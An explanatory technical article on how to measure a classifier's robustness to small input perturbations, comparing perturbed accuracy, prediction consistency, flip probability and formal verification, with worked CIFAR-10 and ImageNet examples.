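# Measuring a classifier's robustness to adversarial perturbation: accuracy, prediction consistency and combined label stability

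## What is perturbed, and which label a prediction is compared with

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier, for example, might label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "ship". Classifiers built by machine learning can do well on ordinary inputs and still change their output when someone alters an input very slightly. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such alterations. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists cases in which altered images led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

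To measure robustness, an evaluator perturbs inputs and compares each new prediction with the correct label of the original input, the classifier's own prediction on the original input, or the correct label of the perturbed input. These labels are often the same, which is perhaps why many papers leave their choice implicit. But they can differ, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) warns that confusing these standards has produced claims in the literature that only appear contradictory.

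### Classifier, label and test set

Let h be the classifier and x an input, so that h(x) is the predicted label. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) defines x as a list of d real numbers and h(x) as one of K classes. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072 and K = 10.

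A neural network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The inputs that receive the same label form a decision region, and the borders between these regions are the decision boundary. A perturbation can therefore shift the scores considerably without changing the label, although even a tiny shift can change it if the original input is close to the boundary.

The correct class of x is its true label, c(x). For photographs, c(x) is roughly the answer a careful person would give, and nobody can evaluate c on every possible image. Evaluators instead use a labelled test set of pairs (x, y) kept apart from the training data, where y is the label recorded for x. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the test set stands in for the future inputs on which performance matters. Recorded labels are sometimes wrong, but the usual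 definitions take y = c(x).

### Which changes count as small

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls an unmodified input from the data, x, a nominal input. A changed version of it is a perturbed input, x'. Only small changes are of interest, because a classifier's output should change when a photograph of a cat is replaced with one of a ship. The evaluator therefore fixes a neighbourhood of x, the set of all inputs that count as small changes of x. The neighbourhood includes x itself, as *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023) specifies in its definition.

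Most neighbourhoods in the literature are balls: all points within a distance ε of x. Distance requires a norm, which is a rule for turning the difference x' − x into a single number. Three are common:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance.
- The "L0 norm" (strictly speaking not a norm) is the number of coordinates that change at all.

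With the L-infinity norm, the neighbourhood is

{x' : ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε}.

The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted for its public leaderboard of robust models. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide it by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by at most 8 steps in either direction, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values in an image can change independently. Counting only whole steps, each value has up to 17 options, so the neighbourhood of one image can contain up to 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits and far too many to test one at a time.

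The choice of norm matters as much as the radius, so a claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it states both. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the predicted class from red traffic light to green. That change is about as small as possible when measured by the number of altered pixels, but it may well be large in the L-infinity norm, because the one pixel can move by far more than 8 steps. Conversely, shifting every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps stays within the L-infinity ball, but the Euclidean distance is about 1.74, well outside the radius of 0.5 that Croce and colleagues set for the L2 norm.

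The radius also depends on the dataset. Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They take such thresholds from earlier work, where the values were chosen so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. They concede that robustness to changes this small is necessary but not sufficient for broader robustness. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is rotated, but its pixel values may be far from the original's.

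An adversarial example is, loosely, a perturbed input that lies within the allowed neighbourhood of the original and that the classifier gets wrong. An attack is a procedure that searches for one. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when Szegedy and others published pairs of images that people could not tell apart but neural networks labelled differently. Definitions differ on whether the classifier must get the original input right. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) starts from correctly classified inputs and counts a perturbation as adversarial if it leads to a misclassification. Croce and colleagues count any allowed perturbation after which the predicted label differs from the correct label y. Since they allow a perturbation of size zero, an image that the classifier already gets wrong has a successful adversarial perturbation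 under their definition.

### One input, a test set, all inputs

Local robustness is a property of a classifier at one input. In the version of Katz and colleagues, h is locally robust at x if

h(x') = h(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

(They write δ for the radius; other authors use r or θ.) Because the property must hold for every point in the neighbourhood, a single bad point violates it, however rare such points are, and finding many harmless perturbations does not prove it. For a given ε, the property either holds or does not. The largest ε for which it holds is the robustness radius of h at x. Katz and colleagues point out that a binary search can find this radius to any desired precision, given a program that can decide whether the property holds for a given ε. They also expect the radius to vary a good deal between inputs, because an input deep inside a decision region should tolerate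 larger changes than one near a boundary.

A robustness result for one input does not apply to others, so researchers usually check many inputs and report the share that pass, as Croce and colleagues do over a test set. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), on anomaly detection in time series, reports the share of series for which a proof of local robustness succeeded. Such a share is an average of local properties. It estimates how often the property would hold for further inputs from the same source, but does not guarantee it for any particular input outside the test set.

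Global robustness concerns all inputs, or all inputs in some region. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that a draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-2, uses the same division into local and global properties. Defining global robustness as local robustness at every input would be too strict. Suppose a photograph of a cat is blended into one of a dog in steps smaller than ε. If h were locally robust at every image along the way, the label could never change, and h would have to label the dog "cat". Any classifier that uses more than one label on a connected space of inputs has a boundary, and it is not locally robust near that boundary.

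Katz and colleagues avoid the difficulty by comparing scores instead of labels. Their global definition requires each label's score to differ by less than a chosen tolerance between any two inputs in a region that are at most a set distance apart. The label can therefore change near a decision boundary without violating the definition. Global properties take more computation to verify than local ones. In 2017, their verification program, Reluplex, could handle local properties of networks with several hundred nodes but global properties of networks with only a few dozen, partly because the global check involves two copies of the network and neither input is fixed.

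Other authors use "global" in a weaker sense. Li and colleagues define a global robustness risk as the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution has at least one violation in its neighbourhood. *gRoMA* (2023) likewise replaces the yes-or-no question with a probabilistic score, arguing that a safety-critical system may be robust enough if adversarial inputs are sufficiently unlikely. Li and colleagues' risk is again an average of a local property, but over a distribution instead of a finite test set. The local property therefore has to be defined first, and its definitions differ in which label they compare a prediction with.

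### What the new prediction should agree with

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, observed that definitions of an adversarial example differ in what they compare with h(x'), the prediction on the perturbed input. They identified three possibilities, which are h(x), the prediction on the original input; c(x), the recorded label of the original input; and c(x'), the correct label of the perturbed input. Each gives a condition that a robust classifier should meet. A fourth condition requires h(x') to match both h(x) and c(x).

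| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| h(x') = h(x) | The perturbed input receives the same label as the nominal input, right or wrong. |
| h(x') = c(x), in practice h(x') = y | The perturbed input receives the correct label of the nominal input. |
| h(x') = c(x') | The perturbed input receives its own correct label. |
| h(x) = h(x') = y | The nominal input and the perturbed input both receive the correct label of the nominal input. |

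The first condition is the only one that does not involve the true label. It measures whether the classifier's output is stable, so a classifier that answered "cat" to every image would satisfy it. The condition h(x') = c(x') is in a sense the most natural, since it tests whether the classifier is right about the input it receives, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that evaluators usually cannot check it, because test sets hold labels only for x. In practice, evaluators can compare the prediction with y instead, which works well as long as the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged.

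Each of the four conditions concerns a single pair, x and x', and becomes a definition of local robustness when it must hold for every x' in the neighbourhood of x. The second and fourth conditions are then equivalent, because x belongs to its own neighbourhood, and a classifier that gives the label y everywhere in it also gives y to x. Li and colleagues can therefore describe the requirement h(x') = c(x) as a combination of accuracy and consistency. The second and fourth conditions still differ when there is only one perturbed version of each input, such as a single noisy copy.

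### The same cat, classified in several ways

Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label y = cat, and x' is a perturbed version within 8/255 of it. To any human viewer x' still shows a cat, so c(x') = cat. In the first case, the classifier labels the original "cat" and the perturbed version "dog". This is the standard adversarial example, and all four conditions fail.

Suppose that a different classifier labels the original photograph "dog". If it also labels the perturbed version "dog", its prediction is stable but wrong, so h(x') = h(x) holds and the other three conditions fail. The perturbation might instead push the image across the decision boundary into the correct region, changing the label from "dog" to "cat". The classifier is then right about the perturbed image, but its prediction has changed because of a perturbation that no one can see. The table adds the two remaining possibilities,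 a prediction that is correct both times and one that moves from one wrong label to another.

| h(x) | h(x') | h(x') = h(x) | h(x') = y | h(x') = c(x') | h(x) = h(x') = y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| cat | dog | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| dog | dog | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| dog | cat | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| dog | frog | fails | fails | fails | fails |

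The columns for y and c(x') agree in every row because the perturbed image still shows a cat. They would differ if someone retouched the photograph into a picture of a dog. A classifier that then predicted "dog" would be right about the new image, but its prediction would not match y.

When the first prediction is correct, as in the top two rows, the conditions give the same result. They can differ only for inputs that the classifier gets wrong before perturbation, and published definitions treat these inputs differently. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) states explicitly that, when the comparison is with h(x), the original prediction may differ from c(x). *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* evaluates only the time series that the network labels correctly, so "same as before" and "correct" mean the same thing there.

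A single paper can also use both standards within a few lines. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness by the ground-truth label, so the classifier must assign y to every point in the ball. They then define the maximal safe radius, the distance from x to the decision boundary, by the classifier's own prediction. For a correctly classified cat, the two definitions are consistent, since the classifier is locally robust at any ε below the maximal safe radius. But if the cat is classified as a dog, local robustness fails at every ε, even though the maximal safe radius may be large if the image lies deep inside the "dog" region. Similarly, the survey by Zhang and colleagues defines robustness in general as the loss of correctness under perturbation, which depends on true labels, but defines local adversarial robustness as h(x) = h(x'), which depends only on the classifier's predictions.

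## Accuracy on perturbed inputs

Perturbed accuracy is the share of test inputs x for which the classifier h gives the perturbed version x' the label y recorded for the original, that is, h(x') = y. Evaluators reuse the original label because nobody has labelled x'. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 50 perturbed versions of each would require 500,000 new labels. Attacks also produce different images for each classifier, so labels collected for one model would be of little use for another.

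Reusing y for a perturbed input assumes that the true label hasn't changed. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) includes this assumption in the definition of common corruptions, such as noise or blur, which change an image's appearance but not its semantic content. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) describe the assumption as standard in the literature for rotated and shifted images.

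Diochnos and colleagues call this the "corrupted instance" definition. The name comes from a slightly different problem, in which a classifier receives a damaged input and has to recover the label of the undamaged one. They trace the condition to work on learning from corrupted inputs, from 2015 onwards, and to a later framework inspired by robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up under the worst data that could occur. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training of a robust network as the problem

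min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, δ for the perturbation x' − x, and S for the set of allowed perturbations. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the label y, and E is the average over pairs (x, y). The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful perturbation, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing θ. The objective uses the same y for every δ, so it carries the label of x over to x'. Mądry and colleagues trace such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald. To evaluate a trained network, one keeps θ fixed, which leaves only the inner problem, and counts errors instead of computing the loss.

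### One perturbation, an average or the worst case

A perturbed accuracy figure means little unless the evaluator also states how they chose x'. Suppose the test set has n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

- **Single:** (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ') = yᵢ], where xᵢ' is one fixed perturbed version of xᵢ.
- **Average:** (1/n) Σᵢ P(h(x') = yᵢ), where x' is a random draw from a chosen distribution of perturbed versions of xᵢ.
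- **Worst case:** (1/n) Σᵢ min 1[h(x') = yᵢ], where the minimum runs over every x' in the neighbourhood of xᵢ.

ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), uses both single-perturbation and average scores. It contains the ImageNet validation images under 15 types of corruption, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Accuracy on one type at one severity is a single-perturbation score. Hendrycks and Dietterich combine the 75 scores to approximate performance on the corruptions that occur in practice. The mix of corruptions strongly affects the combined score. AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline, has an error rate of 43.5% on clean images. Averaged over the five severities, its error rate is 56.5% when the brightness changes and 92.3%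 under impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image.

Robust accuracy is the worst-case form of accuracy on perturbed inputs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at the usual radius of 8/255. To estimate robust accuracy, they run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. The result is an upper bound, because an undiscovered attack might succeed where these did not.

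Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy over random draws if the draws all come from the neighbourhood. If an input's worst-case term is 1, every neighbour receives the label y, so its average is also 1. If the worst-case term is 0, the average cannot be lower. The inequality therefore holds for each input, and so it also holds for the average over the test set.

The restriction on the draws is easy to overlook with Gaussian noise, which has no strict size limit. According to *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023), almost all such noise in high dimensions puts the input at a distance of about σ√d from the original, where σ is the standard deviation for each coordinate. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, a σ of 0.01 gives a Euclidean distance of about 0.55. This is just outside the common L2 radius of 0.5, so average accuracy under the noise and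 worst-case accuracy within the ball are measured on different images, and either could be higher.

The position of the minimum in the formula also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as the minimum over δ of P(h(x + δ) = y). Read literally, this applies the same perturbation to every input, whereas Mądry and colleagues let the attacker choose δ separately for each one. Suppose there are two images and two possible perturbations, each of which fools the classifier on a different image. Accuracy is 50% if the attacker must apply the same perturbation to both images, but 0% if the attacker can choose one for each image.

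Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. If a classifier correctly labels 990 of 1,000 sampled neighbours of an image, its estimated average accuracy for that image is 0.99, but its worst-case accuracy is 0 because a single failure is enough. If every image in the test set behaved like this one, the classifier would have an average perturbed accuracy of 99% and a robust accuracy of 0%. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* expresses the relation in terms of the probability that a noisy version of x receives a given class. Adversarial robustness depends only on whether this probability is below one.

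*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) tested networks on rotated and shifted images. Standard networks performed reasonably well on random rotations and shifts, but a grid search for the most harmful combination cut accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, and from 99% to 26% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Such a search is feasible because a rotation and a shift together have only three parameters. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which gives 775 versions of every image. A finer grid of 7,500 versions, used in some experiments, lowered accuracy only slightly further.

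Some procedures lie between the average and the worst case. The "worst-of-k" method, which the same paper uses in training, draws k random perturbations of an image and keeps the most harmful one. With k = 1 this is ordinary random perturbation. For the image above, the classifier is right on a random neighbour with probability 0.99, so it is right on all k independent draws with probability 0.99^k. That is 0.90 for ten draws, 0.37 for a hundred and practically zero for a thousand. A "worst-case" score based on random samples therefore depends on how many samples the evaluator took.

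*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) discusses a smoother alternative that replaces the average loss with its q-norm. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an image with an error probability of 0.01 gets the value 0.01^(1/q). This is 0.01 at q = 1, 0.1 at q = 2 and 0.63 at q = 10, and it approaches the worst-case value of 1 as q grows. However, 0.63 is not a proportion of images or perturbations, and the paper objects that q has no clear relationship to robustness, which makes it hard to choose or interpret. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection.

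### Neighbour accuracy

Zhong, Tian and Ray report perturbed accuracy for each image separately, as neighbour accuracy, because an average over a whole test set does not show which inputs are fragile. They generate natural variants of an image, called its neighbours, and compute the percentage of them, including the original, that the network classifies correctly. For example, a network that is right on the original and on four of five variants has a neighbour accuracy of 5/6, or 83.3%, for that image. A classification is correct if it matches the label of the original image, so neighbour accuracy is the average form of perturbed accuracy, estimated from a sample.

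In the main experiments, each variant combined a random rotation of up to 30 degrees with a random shift of up to three pixels horizontally and vertically. Zhong and colleagues used 50 variants per image and trained three kinds of network on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They called an image weak if its neighbour accuracy fell below a threshold, and they tried thresholds of 0.75 and 0.50.

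On CIFAR-10, 42% of the test images had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, and 20% were below 0.50. The networks classified between 89.0% and 90.6% of the unmodified test images correctly, so errors on unmodified images can account for at most about 11 of those 42 percentage points. Therefore, at least roughly three in ten test images were classified correctly when unmodified but had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75.

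Weak images tended to lie near the boundaries between classes. Zhong and colleagues represented each image by the output of the network's second-to-last layer, then divided its distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the centre of the nearest other class. At the 0.75 threshold, this ratio averaged 0.80 for weak images and 0.56 for the rest in one of the CIFAR-10 networks. The networks also tended to assign the variants of a weak image to several wrong classes. Variants of one bird image, which had a neighbour accuracy of 0.49, were misclassified as an aeroplane, a cat or a dog depending on the angle.

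Fragility seems to depend partly on the image, not only on the network. For 60% of CIFAR-10 images, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of the networks trained on that dataset. The share was 76% for Fashion-MNIST and 81% for SVHN.

### Old errors, new errors and lucky corrections

Perturbed accuracy does not assume that the classifier was right about x, which Diochnos and colleagues count as an advantage over comparing h(x') with h(x). But the score mixes existing errors with errors that the perturbation caused. Under a single fixed perturbation, it also counts an input as a success if the classifier was wrong about x and happens to be right about x'.

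Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 100 images, with one noisy copy of each:

| | Right, then right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Classifier B | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

Classifiers A and B both have a clean accuracy of 90% and a perturbed accuracy of 80%. But the noise changed 10 of A's predictions and 18 of B's from correct to wrong. B's perturbed accuracy matches A's only because the noise also corrected eight of B's wrong predictions, which has nothing to do with robustness.

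Averaging over many perturbations does not remove the problem. If a network gets a photograph wrong but 45 of its 50 variants right, the neighbour accuracy is 45/51, or 0.88, and the image counts as robust at either threshold. In the worst-case form, correct predictions on the variants cannot raise the score, because an error on x itself already makes the term 0. But errors on unperturbed inputs still lower the score, so a low robust accuracy may partly reflect a classifier that was already inaccurate on those inputs.

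### How much accuracy is lost

Subtracting perturbed accuracy from clean accuracy is the obvious way to remove existing errors from the score. Several definitions of robustness fit this approach. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* quotes a draft ISO standard that defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its level of performance. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* calls a network robust to a corruption if it performs about as well on corrupted samples as on clean ones.

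The loss can be absolute or relative:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy

relative drop = (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / clean accuracy

The choice can reverse a ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich's results can be used to compare AlexNet with ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network. The corrupted accuracies below are averages over all 15 corruption types and five severities, calculated from their published error rates. The ResNet-50 figures are approximate because the published ratios are rounded.

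| | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21.1% | 35.4 points | 63% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.0% | 37.1 points | 49% |

AlexNet loses fewer percentage points of accuracy than ResNet-50, so it is more robust by absolute drop. But ResNet-50 loses a smaller share of its original accuracy, which makes it more robust by relative drop, and its accuracy on corrupted inputs is about 18 points higher.

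Hendrycks and Dietterich based their main conclusion on the absolute drop. Their "Relative mCE" (mCE stands for mean corruption error) divides a network's absolute drop on each corruption type by AlexNet's and averages the results, so "relative" means relative to AlexNet, not to the network's own clean accuracy. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 against AlexNet's 100, where lower is better. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that better accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images. Measured by the relative drop, however, robustness improved considerably, since ResNet-50 keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images and AlexNet only 37%. Some other networks also have a better Relative mCE than ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 scores 92.8, although it makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%).

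Either kind of drop can mislead when reported alone. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on 10% of the test images both before and after any perturbation that preserves the true labels, so its drop is zero. A good classifier can also have a small drop even though many of its predictions changed, because the absolute drop equals the share of predictions that the perturbation made wrong minus the share that it corrected. The two classifiers tested on noisy copies both have a drop of 10 points, one from 10 − 0 and the other from 18 − 8. If a perturbation made ten predictions wrong and corrected ten others, the drop would be zero even though the classifier had changed its answer on 20 images.

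## Prediction consistency

Prediction consistency is the share of inputs for which h(x') = h(x), whether or not either prediction is correct. It falls when predictions change, while accuracy can stay the same even if many predictions change, because new errors and corrections cancel out. The single, average and worst-case formulas for perturbed accuracy apply to consistency if h(xᵢ) replaces yᵢ. The average form becomes (1/n) Σᵢ P(h(x') = h(xᵢ)), and the worst-case form becomes (1/n) Σᵢ min 1[h(x') = h(xᵢ)]. None of these formulas uses the true label, so an evaluator needs only the inputs and the classifier's predictions.

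### Flip probability

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced a measure of average consistency together with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-P consists of short sequences of frames, most of which show a photograph changing step by step. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) lists its ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. The flip probability is the probability that the predicted class changes from one frame to the next, which *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) writes, in slightly different notation, as

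FP = P(h(xₜ) ≠ h(xₜ₋₁)).

Noise sequences need a different formula because, as *NoisyMix* (2022) points out, their frames are not temporally related. Each frame has its own random noise, so evaluators compare it with the clean image instead of the previous frame. Only this formula equals one minus average consistency, because in the other sequences both images in a comparison are usually perturbed.

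Comparing each frame with the previous one can rank networks differently from comparing each frame with the clean image. Suppose a sequence has 31 frames, the first of them clean, and one network predicts "cat" for the first 11 and "dog" for the remaining 20. Its prediction changes once in 30 steps, so its flip probability is 3%, although 67% of the perturbed frames receive a different label from the clean image. A second network that alternates between "cat" and "dog" has a flip probability of 100%, but only 50% of its perturbed frames receive a different label from the clean image. The frame-to-frame version suits video, where flickering predictions are a nuisance, but it is a weaker measure of whether the network keeps its original prediction.

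Published results usually give the mean flip rate. The evaluator divides the network's flip probability for each perturbation by AlexNet's, then averages the ratios. A low rate therefore means few changes compared with AlexNet, but readers cannot tell from the rate alone how often the predictions change.

High average consistency does not imply high worst-case consistency. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence made networks considerably more stable under common perturbations, even though attackers had already bypassed it. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) examined the difference between average and worst-case consistency for individual inputs. They modelled perturbations that might occur by accident, such as measurement errors, estimated the probability that a prediction would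 stay the same, and compared this probability with the distance to the nearest input that receives a different label.

Two inputs can be equally far from the decision boundary and still differ in average consistency. If the boundary curves around an input, random perturbations in many directions will cross it, but fewer will if the boundary bends away. Scher and Trügler found that distance to the boundary and average consistency ranked the test inputs partly differently on two small datasets, one of flower measurements and one of radar signals. They used 10,000 random perturbations for each input and warn that their sampling method suits only data with few dimensions.

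### The property that verifiers prove

The worst-case form of prediction consistency at a single input x is local robustness, which Katz and colleagues define as h(x') = h(x) for every x' within ε of x. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, use the same definition and note that programs based on automated reasoning rely on it. These programs, called verifiers, analyse the whole neighbourhood at once instead of testing its points individually. Developers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020.

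A verifier can check this property using only the network, an input and a neighbourhood, without the true label. If a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the verifier may well correctly prove that every image within 8/255 of it also receives the label "dog", even though that label is wrong throughout the neighbourhood. To measure robust accuracy, an evaluator must therefore replace h(x) with y in the property or discard the misclassified inputs first.

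The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), on formal methods for neural networks, defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. Its introduction describes a classifier as a function that computes class probabilities and returns the most probable label. If the output is this label, stability is prediction consistency. The standard allows both yes-or-no questions about stability and open-ended ones, such as how large the largest stable domain is.

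The standard refers to correctness elsewhere in its discussion of robustness. Its example of a local robustness property starts with an image that the network correctly classifies as a car, and requires the label "car" for all rotations within 5 degrees. For such an image, a consistent prediction is also correct. The standard also says that a stability check can help determine whether performance "can hold" over a domain, where the 2022 draft had "will hold". The weaker wording is more accurate, because performance depends on true labels and a stable prediction may be wrong.

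A draft of the next part of the series, on statistical methods, distinguishes robustness, the ability to maintain a level of performance, from stability, the ability to produce an invariant output under specified perturbations (ISO/IEC, 2025).

### The case for leaving out the label

Consistency compares a classifier's predictions before and after perturbation, so an existing error does not lower the score if the predicted label stays the same. Two classifiers with the same clean and perturbed accuracy can therefore differ in consistency. On 100 images, classifier A was right both before and after perturbation on 80 and wrong both times on 10, while classifier B, with the same two accuracy scores, was right both times on 72 and wrong both times on 2. If the images that were wrong both times kept the same wrong label, A's consistency is 90% and B's is 74%. Even if those labels all changed,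 A's consistency is still higher, at 80% compared with 72%.

Prediction consistency can also be measured when nobody knows the correct answer. Scher and Trügler give the example of an insurer that uses a classifier to decide whether a customer is eligible for a product. If a rejected customer challenges the decision, the insurer may want to show that slightly different input values would not have changed it, but there may be no recorded "true" eligibility to compare the decision with. The insurer could also check every prediction beforehand and pass the less robust ones to a human.

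Similar tests exist for text. The ISO/IEC draft suggests swapping neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, or adding random web addresses to social media posts, and checking whether the output changes. The score is the percentage of failed tests. Since the tests compare one output with another, they need no annotated data.

### Measured consistency and accuracy

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) studied whether consistent language models also tend to be accurate. They tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to be judged positive or negative (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They ran each example in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures. Temperature controls how random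 a model's output is.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues counted a model as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer in all 24 configurations. This is worst-case consistency over a finite set, although no single configuration serves as the nominal input. They computed it from the model's answers alone, to keep it as independent as possible from the performance scores, which depend on the correct answers.

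Across the combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, all models scored between 95% and 97%, but their consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model becomes robust once it has mastered a task, and that measuring robustness separately may deserve less emphasis.

Part of this relation follows from arithmetic. With 100 questions and 24 configurations, a model gives 2,400 answers. At 99.5% accuracy, only 12 of them are wrong, so at least 88 questions must have 24 correct and therefore identical answers. At 97%, there are 72 errors, so the guaranteed minimum consistency is only 28%. The observed values are much higher than these minimums. They are also higher than a baseline that treats the 24 answers to a question as independent, which gives 0.97^24, or 48%, for a model with 97% accuracy.

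However, the baseline is easy to beat. If a model gives the same wrong answers to the same three questions every time, its accuracy is 97% and its consistency is 100%. A result above the baseline may therefore mean only that errors cluster on hard questions.

An inaccurate model can still be consistent, because it can repeat its errors. In ToRR, another benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analysed, the model with by far the lowest accuracy on one dataset of financial questions (4%) had the highest robustness score of 14 models (0.63). ToRR measures robustness by how much a model's score on an example varies between configurations. If a model always fails, its score doesn't vary, even if it gives a different wrong answer each time. Consistency computed from the answers would at least reflect those changes.

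Models with similar accuracy did not always have similar consistency. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the language models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56% respectively.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusion to light changes that preserve meaning, and they did not test adversarial attacks. Salvatore and colleagues found that an accurate CIFAR-10 network had 0% robust accuracy, which suggests that the conclusion does not extend to such attacks. Every image that the network classified correctly had a neighbour that it labelled differently, so its worst-case consistency could be at most 5.22%, the share of images that it misclassified before any attack.

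### Perfectly consistent and mostly wrong

High consistency doesn't imply that a classifier is good. The simplest counterexample is a classifier that labels every image "cat", which has 100% consistency but only 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Its flip probability is zero, and a verifier could prove its local robustness at every input for every ε. It would also pass any other test that only checks whether the output changes.

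Non-constant classifiers can have the same problem. Suppose a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and 80% consistency, and we rename its outputs in a cycle, so that it outputs "dog" instead of "cat", "ship" instead of "dog", and so on through the ten classes. Two predictions agree after the renaming exactly when they agreed before, so consistency is still 80% for every kind of perturbation. But every previously correct prediction is now wrong, so accuracy is at most 10%. Any measure based only on whether predictions agree gives the two classifiers the same score.

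Defenders of the measure can fairly reply that it was never meant to assess correctness, and that reporting clean accuracy beside it exposes both of these classifiers. But clean accuracy requires labels, and without them a high consistency score cannot by itself distinguish a good classifier from a useless one.

### Why consistency everywhere means a constant classifier

For a fixed ε, only a constant classifier can be consistent at every input, as the example of blending a cat photograph into a dog photograph showed. This is true even if the radius of the neighbourhood varies from input to input, as long as it is never zero.

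Suppose h is locally constant everywhere, meaning that every input has some ball around it on which h gives a single label. Let a be an image that h labels "cat", and suppose that another image b receives a different label. The images

z(t) = a + t(b − a), with t running from 0 to 1,

form a straight path from a to b. All of them are possible inputs, because each pixel value lies between its values in a and b. Now follow the path from a and let t* be the point up to which every image is labelled "cat". Any ball around z(t*), however small, contains earlier images on the path, which h labels "cat". It also contains an image with another label, either z(t*) itself or one just beyond it, since otherwise the stretch of "cat" labels would continue. Therefore h is not constant on any ball around z(t*), which contradicts the assumption. No such b can exist, and h labels every image "cat".

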